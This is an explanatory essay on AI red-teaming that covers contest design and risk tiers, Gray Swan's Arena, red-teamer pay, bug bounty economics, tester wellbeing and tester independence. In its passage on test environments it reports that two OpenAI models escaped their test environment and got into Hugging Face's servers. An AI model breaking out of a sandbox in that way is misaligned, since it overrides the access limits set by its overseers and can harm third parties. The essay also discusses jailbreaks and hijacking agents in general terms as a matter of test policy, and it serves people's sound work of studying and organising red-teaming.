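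A small number of people do much of both the good and the harm. Benincasa writes in War on the Rocks that China relies on a relatively small pool of elite civilian hackers to find critical weaknesses. One researcher, Yuki Chen, accounted for 68 per cent of the reports that a leading Qihoo 360 team made to Microsoft. Averages are therefore misleading, because a programme could train thousands of harmless hobbyists and have nearly all its effect through three people.

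### Recruiting students

The capture-the-flag contests serve the Chinese state mainly by training and identifying recruits. Cary and Benincasa counted 129 different contests since 2004, 54 of them annual. Their sponsors include the army, the police ministry and the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency. One contest drew more than 35,000 participants in one year. Another adds all its semi-finalists to a national talent database, though the researchers could not establish who uses it.

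The strangest case is the Zhujian Cup, which 200 students from 29 universities attended at the end of December 2023. They had to fill in a political background form and promise secrecy. They also agreed to delete any data they acquired and remove any "backdoor" programs they had left on the target system. Ordinary contests use an artificial target, so students would have nothing to clean up. Cary and Benincasa suspect the students were attacking a real intelligence target, but say they have no conclusive proof.

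Western governments also recruit at contests, but students who then take government jobs do so by choice. China's system is unusual in its scale and in requiring people to hand over their discoveries.

It has also become harder to study. The Tianfu Cup returned in January 2026 after two years without a contest. *China Revives Tianfu Cup Hacking Contest Under Increased Secrecy* reports that the police ministry now organises it and that little information about it is public. The contests may also help defenders. Benincasa told Insurance Journal (2025) that Chinese events increasingly include Chinese cars, phones and computers as targets. Attacking those products is a good way to find out what needs fixing.

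An AI contest could be used the same way. If the organiser passed successful attacks on foreign models to an intelligence agency and kept them from the developers, honest players would be helping spies. Governments already sponsor AI contests for safety purposes, so organisers should say before the event who will receive the attacks, and in what order. Players could then decide whether to take part.

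### What is different about AI?

Fooling a chatbot takes less skill than breaking into an iPhone, which makes misuse easier but also means that training adds less to what a malicious person can already do. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that in the company's first contest, in 2024, open models from Chinese developers were often the easiest to break and gave way within minutes, while models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours. If a weaker chatbot will write the same scam email, a criminal doesn't need to break the best-defended one.

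Attacks on agents are more worrying because they take more expertise, so a course in them teaches a criminal more. An attack used in the contest may also work on real shops, so whether the contest does more good than harm depends largely on how quickly developers receive the attack and block it.

An attack on one AI product can also work on others, as some did in the late 2025 contest, so a dishonest player could use the same attack in many places. If an organiser tells only the sponsors about an attack, other companies' customers remain exposed to a method that hundreds of players may have seen.

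Anyone can download an open-weight model and retrain it until it stops refusing requests, so they don't need a jailbreak. No provider can stop them by closing their account. Teaching people to jailbreak therefore gives them little that they couldn't get from an open-weight model, unless a closed model can do something dangerous that no open one can. A cautious organiser could teach beginners on an old open-weight model, since anything they get from it is already available to anyone who wants it.

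### Why a few dangerous tests need different rules

The average contestant's behaviour is a poor guide to a contest's risk when one person could cause a catastrophe. Suppose 5,000 people enter a public contest to get a model to help with a biological weapon, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of using what they find to cause $10 billion of harm. The chance that someone does so is about 0.5 per cent, and the expected harm is 5,000 × 0.000001 × $10 billion, or $50 million. If the organiser admitted only 50 people, the expected harm would fall to $500,000, even if vetting failed to screen out anyone dangerous.

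A contest with 50 people would also find fewer flaws than one with 5,000, but probably not a hundred times fewer, since a few skilled players can have an outsized influence on the results. The organiser clearly has reason to accept a loss of testers when the flaws could help someone build a biological weapon, but has no reason to accept even a small loss when they only make a film guide give away endings.

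Biologists who test a model for dangerous knowledge may learn little from its answers. The more serious risk is that one of them leaves with a jailbreak that people without their training could use to get the same answers. A good test would therefore control what testers can keep as well as who can take part.

Another hazard of hacking tests is that the model itself is a weapon. Someone with access to GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off, as in the Zero Energy test, would need little training to do damage, so for such tests, who can use the model matters more than what they have been taught.

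Organisers can reduce these dangers by using harmless substitutes. For example, they could give the model an invented recipe for a nonexistent substance, tell it never to reveal the recipe, and ask players to extract that instead of instructions for a weapon. The substitute is imperfect because a developer may have trained the model to protect real weapons information much more strongly than an invented secret. A large public contest could still find general weaknesses, and a few vetted experts could then test whether those weaknesses also expose real weapons information.

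### How Gray Swan divides its testers

Gray Swan's Arena already separates tests by risk. Fredrikson told Kahn that every model on the public platform has its guardrails on. The company also runs private arenas for leading AI developers, sometimes with models that have no guardrails. Only people it has vetted can take part in those arenas, and they must sign confidentiality agreements.

The public rules also make participants responsible for their AI agents. A human has to direct each agent, and Gray Swan bans participants from the current contest and future ones if they ignore an agent that does something it shouldn't. This is sensible because a player could otherwise leave an agent running overnight and blame it for whatever it broke into.

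The test environment has to be safe too, since an attack can escape even if every participant is honest. Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing* reports that in July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and got into Hugging Face's servers. Gray Swan builds simulated environments for its tests, then attacks them itself and has outsiders do the same, to see whether anything can get out. During a contest, it watches for signs that an agent has found an unknown weakness and used it to escape.

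These are Fredrikson's descriptions of his own company's rules. Gray Swan doesn't appear to have published how it vets participants, how many it has banned or whether anything has ever leaked. That information would help developers decide whether to trust the platform and give other organisers something to copy.

The two levels of access are a good start, but risk also varies within each level. The table below is a judgement about how an organiser might divide the work further.

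| Kind of test | What a dishonest player could take away | Who should take part |
|---|---|---|
| Making a guardrailed chatbot break a minor rule | A trick that is easy to learn elsewhere | Anyone |
| Hijacking a guardrailed agent in a pretend shop | An attack that may work on real shops until developers block it | Anyone who agrees to the rules, provided developers get each attack at once |
| Measuring a model's hacking ability with its safeguards off | The use of a powerful hacking tool | Vetted people, on a network with no connection to the outside |
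| Looking for help with a biological weapon | Dangerous instructions, or a jailbreak that produces them | A few vetted experts, who cannot take their results away |

Vetting will miss some people. Williams held a senior job at a company that made hacking tools for governments, and would presumably have passed most background checks until investigators caught him. For the last two kinds of test, an organiser should assume that one of the people it has vetted is untrustworthy. The organiser could have testers work on machines it controls, record everything they do and require a second person to approve any export of results.

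Strict vetting can also exclude good testers who lack the usual credentials. A bank or defence contractor can vouch for its employees, but a lawyer who tests chatbots at home has nobody to do so. The public contests partly solve this by giving newcomers a history that an organiser can check. If a player has made 1,000 attempts on the Arena, Gray Swan can see whether they reported a fault in the scoring system or exploited it, and whether they kept control of their agents. Gray Swan still can't tell from this history whether the player would sell an attack to a criminal for $100,000.

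## Can people make a living as AI red teamers, and on what terms?

A few AI red teamers earn very high salaries at the companies that build the models. Most other people who test AI systems probably can't make a living from it, because bounties and prizes pay only for success and private engagements are short. The work can also be distressing, and nearly all of it depends on developers for money, access or both.

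### What the jobs pay

The big developers mostly want people who can already do the work. Anthropic's *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* (2026), a job advertisement from July, calls for experience in security testing and in jailbreaking models, and for "a public body of work" such as blog posts or published bounty reports. OpenAI's *Red Team Specialist* is for someone with deep knowledge of either hacking or model testing and a working knowledge of the other. OpenAI's *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* calls for at least eight years' technical experience with biological, chemical or similar weapons risks. OpenAI's *Researcher, Automated Red Teaming* is for someone to build software that finds a model's failures.

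Public bodies hire testers too. The UK AI Security Institute was recruiting for its *Misuse Red Team* until 30 September 2026, and its earlier advertisement for an *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist* was listed on a job board as a junior post. The Alan Turing Institute in London wanted a researcher for its Offensive Security Unit, part of a government programme on AI security. Trajectory Labs offered contract work in late 2025, seeking a tester for a leading AI developer's unreleased products.

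| Employer and work | Advertised pay |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, automating red teaming | $295,000 to $445,000 a year |
| Anthropic, attacking its products | $320,000 to $405,000 a year |
| OpenAI, hacking | $198,000 to $320,000 a year, plus equity |
| OpenAI, biology | $158,400 to $320,000 a year, plus equity |
| AI Security Institute, misaligned models | 65,000 to 145,000 a year, presumably in pounds |
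| The Alan Turing Institute, AI security research | £45,505 to £51,465 a year |
| Trajectory Labs, two-month contract | $50 to $80 an hour |

The highest advertised pay is for a job automating red teaming. The Turing Institute's top salary is less than a quarter of Anthropic's lowest, so public bodies depend on some good testers caring about more than money. Eight 40-hour weeks for Trajectory Labs would pay between $16,000 and $25,600, and the tester would then have to find other work. These advertisements show what a few employers will pay, but nobody seems to have published a reliable count of vacancies, and the number of people earning these amounts could be quite small.

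Anthropic's request for published work can be difficult for newcomers to meet, because the confidentiality terms of its own bounty and of OpenAI's biology bounty can stop testers from showing their best findings to future employers.

Invited networks offer much less work. Members of OpenAI's *Red Teaming Network* sometimes work only five to ten hours a year. OpenAI pays them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches red teaming network to root out AI risks*, but even at $200 an hour, ten hours would come to only $2,000. That suits people with another income, such as professors or doctors. Some outside experts have received no money. Gillespie and colleagues describe AI companies rewarding them with prestige, free use of a model or the prospect of a job.

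### Bug bounties as a precedent

Suppose a tester working under a bug bounty spends three weeks looking for weaknesses in a shop's website and finds none. The shop has learned something useful but owes the tester nothing. If the tester does find a weakness but somebody else reported it the day before, the tester usually still gets nothing.

*Bounty Everything* (Ellis and Stevens, 2022) describes bug bounty work as piecework. Companies pay by the bug, on terms that vary greatly between companies, and hunters lack the job security and access that in-house security staff have. Ellis and Stevens argue that badly designed bounties let companies release unfinished software and rely on workers without job security to find the faults. The report draws on more than 40 interviews, according to SIWPS, a Columbia University institute that helped launch it. The interviews can show how hunters are treated,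 but there are too few to establish how common bad treatment is.

The income figures are old, and they suggest that few bug bounty hunters made a good living. In a HackerOne survey of nearly 1,700 hackers, reported in Dark Reading's *You Break It, They Buy It*, about 14 per cent said that bounties supplied at least 90 per cent of their income. Only about 12 per cent made at least $20,000 a year, and about 3 per cent made at least $100,000. Some of those who relied on bounties were probably living on very little, or in countries where living costs are low.

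Even the most productive bug hunters did not always earn much. Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019) looked at the top 1 per cent of participants in Facebook's programme, a group of seven people. They averaged 0.87 bugs a month and $34,255 a year, slightly less than a pest control worker earned in Mississippi. They may also have earned bounties from other companies, which these data would not include.

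Hunters also have little bargaining power. A few large firms, such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, run bounties for many clients and make money as intermediaries. *The platformization of cybersecurity* cites earlier research finding that these firms shape hunters' working conditions and effectively turn them into gig workers. The company that receives a report normally decides what it is worth. *Bug Hunters' Perspectives* (Akgul et al., 2023) surveyed and interviewed hunters and found that their worst problems were companies that didn't reply and disputes over reports. AI testers will probably face more such disputes when a finding rests on a judgement about harm.

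### Would higher bounties help?

In July 2024, Google roughly tripled the top rewards in its main bounty programme, after hardly changing them since 2013. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compares the bugs that Google received before and after the increase. The comparison stops at the end of 2024, before AI tools for finding bugs became popular.

Google received about 13 more bugs a month after it raised rewards, a rise of roughly 37 per cent, though the statistics don't firmly establish that the money caused the overall rise. The response was clearer for the most valuable bugs, for which Wang and colleagues found a high elasticity. Elasticity here is the percentage change in the number of bugs divided by the percentage change in the average reward, so if rewards rose by 50 per cent and bugs by 100 per cent, it would be 2. The high elasticity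 for valuable bugs suggests that skilled hunters respond to money.

Google's increase in rewards drew experienced hunters towards more valuable targets and attracted a few very productive newcomers, but it did not bring in more new hunters overall. Google was the only large company to raise its rewards in that period, so some of those newcomers may have moved from a competitor's programme. Most of the study's researchers worked at Google and used its private data, so the results are hard for outsiders to check.

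Even with higher pay, most participants in this programme couldn't make a living from it. Over two years, 487 people found 957 vulnerabilities, or about two each. Wang and colleagues point out that pay depends on luck as well as effort, because a hunter can't know whether a bug exists or how long it will take to find. An AI developer that raises its bounties would probably get better reports from a few excellent testers, but beginners still wouldn't earn a reliable income.

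There is plenty of room to raise bounties for safety flaws. Tom Quinn reported for Digit that OpenAI's new safety bounty paid up to $7,500 for a flaw, while its security bounty paid up to $100,000. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* counted only six rewarded flaws in the safety programme, and an average payment of $250 over the previous three months. The post is undated, so the count may well be out of date. Its author thinks the most likely reason for the low figures is that OpenAI's products were already fairly robust, but also suspects that too few people knew about the programme or that OpenAI was keeping payments down. At $50 an hour, the bottom of Trajectory Labs' pay range, $250 would pay for five hours, including all the time spent on ideas that failed.

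### Why prizes leave most players unpaid

Suppose a developer offers $40,000 for attacks on an agent and divides it equally among the ten best players. If 200 people each spend 20 hours on the contest, the prize averages $10 per hour of work. The ten winners make $200 an hour and the other 190 players make nothing.

The developer benefits from all 200. Say each player makes 50 attempts to get the agent to send out a customer list, and every attempt fails. If p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting that equal to 5 per cent gives the highest success rate that is still reasonably plausible, which for a large n is about

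p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

After 10,000 failures, the developer can be fairly confident that attacks like these work less than 0.03 per cent of the time. With only the ten winners' 500 attempts, that limit would have been 0.6 per cent, so the unpaid players lowered it by a factor of 20. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which they are not, since players copy each other and some are much better than others, but the developer still learns something from failed attacks.

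Prizes remain popular because they are simple and cheap. In the Arena's late-2025 contest, sponsors paid about 15 cents in prizes per attempt. Paying a fixed amount for each attempt would encourage people to submit thousands of useless ones, especially now that AI agents can write them. Paying by the hour would require organisers to check who had really worked, and probably to limit how many people could enter.

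An organiser could keep the prizes and also pay a modest fee to anyone who made, say, 30 clearly different attempts and kept usable notes, whether or not any succeeded. The fee would matter most to players who couldn't otherwise afford to give up a weekend's wages. In the survey by Akgul and colleagues, bug hunters ranked learning alongside money as the main benefits of the work, so unpaid hours are not a complete loss. But they ranked reputation among the least important motives, so organisers probably can't rely on publicity in place of pay.

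### What the work can do to people

Testers who hijack a simulated email agent don't usually see anything upsetting, but those who look for child abuse material, racist propaganda or encouragement of suicide have to get the model to produce it, then read it and write it up.

In *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) surveyed 67 people who handled harmful content for a living and interviewed 22. One tester described reading white supremacist blogs to learn the language used there and bring it back to the team. Some participants reported guilt, intrusive thoughts or a constant sense of threat. Zhang and colleagues also found that the better people were at making a model misbehave, the worse they could feel about themselves.

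Only nine of the survey respondents and seven of the interviewees did red teaming, so the study can't show how common these problems are among AI red teamers. The overall survey results were also milder than the interviews might suggest. Respondents rated their sleep between fair and good on average, and nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare. People who spent more hours a week with harmful content tended to sleep worse. The red teamers spent a median of 15 hours a week with it, while most respondents spent 30 to 40.

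Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, think red teaming carries a risk of its own because testers actively help create the material. A tester may have to think like a racist, whereas a content moderator looks at a racist message that somebody else wrote. The paper cites a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants showed physical signs of stress when they gave electric shocks to a character they knew was not real. They showed less stress when they could only read the character's replies.

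That makes the risk plausible, but stress during an experiment is very different from lasting harm. Pendse and colleagues' other comparisons, with soldiers who killed people and slaughterhouse workers, are weaker because their victims were real. They acknowledge that testers of Anthropic's early models felt positively about the task. Perhaps some people find this work interesting or even fun, while others should never do it.

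### Protections, and whether they work

Pendse and colleagues borrow protections from four professions that do similar work.

| Profession | What AI testers could copy |
|---|---|
| Actors | Leave the role behind after each session, for instance by using a separate account for testing, and talk it over with colleagues |
| Therapists | Take on varied assignments, so that nobody deals with the same kind of abuse every day |
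| Conflict photographers | Prepare before seeing disturbing material, and learn their own signs of strain, such as drinking more |
| Content moderators | Limit exposure, get support from peers and confidential counsellors, and hear what improved as a result of their work |

There seems to be no evidence yet that any of these protections works for AI red teamers. The closest evidence is about content moderators. Pendse and colleagues cite research by Spence and others in which moderators who talked to colleagues were less distressed, as were those who had mental health services available. Using the services was not significantly linked to lower distress, but counselling may still help, since the moderators who sought it may have been the most distressed to begin with.

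Some moderators also avoided counsellors because they feared that the counsellor would report them to their employer, and others because they didn't want to upset the counsellor with what they had seen. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, everyone had access to professional support, but only five of the nine red teamers had used it. Gillespie and colleagues criticise organisers who treat an unused on-call therapist as proof that nobody needed one.

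Testing software may help a little. One tester told Zhang and colleagues that using a prepared list of prompts was reassuring because somebody else had thought them up. An automated attacker could spare people from writing the worst prompts, but someone might still have to read the answers. Pendse and colleagues warn that automation could leave people with only the strangest and most disturbing cases.

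If talking to colleagues does help, the usual terms of employment make it difficult. A contractor who works alone at home has no colleagues to talk to, and a non-disclosure agreement may make testers afraid to talk to anyone else. Pendse and colleagues suggest that such agreements may not cover a tester's feelings, so testers from different companies could meet to discuss the strain without revealing the flaws they have found. They also propose a professional body, modelled on the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA, that could negotiate for paid recovery time and help contract workers get health insurance. Employers could start by stating in the contract that testers may discuss how the work affects them.

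These three accounts of the strain are not fully independent, since Jina Suh of Microsoft Research is an author of all three. Researchers elsewhere could follow a few hundred testers for a year, including people who do only agent security, and compare teams that have these protections with teams that don't.

### Can a tester be independent of the developer?

A developer can arrange a flattering test without lying. It could choose 50 testers, ask them to look for problems it has already worked on, and have them sign agreements that let it decide what to publish. It could then announce that 50 outside experts had tested the model. Gillespie and colleagues report that some critics call red teaming "security theater", a performance that distracts the public from a reckless release. They add that it is unclear how many of the problems red teams find get fixed.

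Testers on the payroll may be unable to turn down a request or speak publicly about what worries them. As Dan Geer learned at @stake, criticising an important company can cost a security specialist their job. Volunteers have more freedom to speak, but Gillespie and colleagues point out that they still need a developer's permission to use its model and its goodwill to get anything changed. (All four of these critics work for Microsoft, which also sells AI, though they say they used none of its internal information.)

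Developers have good reasons to control some of this. Testing a product before release lets them fix problems before anyone gets hurt, and they can't give everyone early access. Tests involving biological weapons also require vetted testers, so OpenAI's biosafety specialist reviews applications to the company's biology bounty and invites known experts. The Decoder reported that members of OpenAI's network could still publish research and work elsewhere, though they had to sign non-disclosure agreements.

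Developers may also want honest results out of self-interest. Gillespie and colleagues note that business customers want chatbots that don't make things up, and that the first company to provide them could capture the market. This incentive is good when the customer suffers from a flaw and can see who caused it, but much weaker when the victim is a stranger, as in an attack carried out with a model's help.

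Some details of a test don't need to be secret. A developer could publish how many people took part, who chose them, how many hours they worked, what they were told to look for and how many serious findings remain unfixed. That would let readers distinguish 50 experts who spent a month on a model from 50 who spent an afternoon.

Public funding removes some of the pressure. A tester at the AI Security Institute can criticise a model without risking a bonus from the company that made it. But the institute describes itself as working with developers, and it needs their cooperation to test unreleased models or models with their safeguards turned off. A company that disliked the institute's findings could become less helpful unless the law required access. A government that wants AI companies to invest in its country may not welcome criticism of their models either.

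Alternatively, developers could pay into a common fund whose managers choose the testers and what they test. A tester's next job would then not depend on pleasing the company they had just criticised. But a company could stop contributing after a bad report, so the fund would need multi-year commitments or a compulsory fee.

Testers can use open models without anyone's permission. For the leading closed models, outsiders could at least insist on the right to publish some of their findings. A report on bounties for finding harmful algorithms, summarised by AIhub, recommends paying fairly, recruiting from outside computer science and guaranteeing some form of public disclosure.
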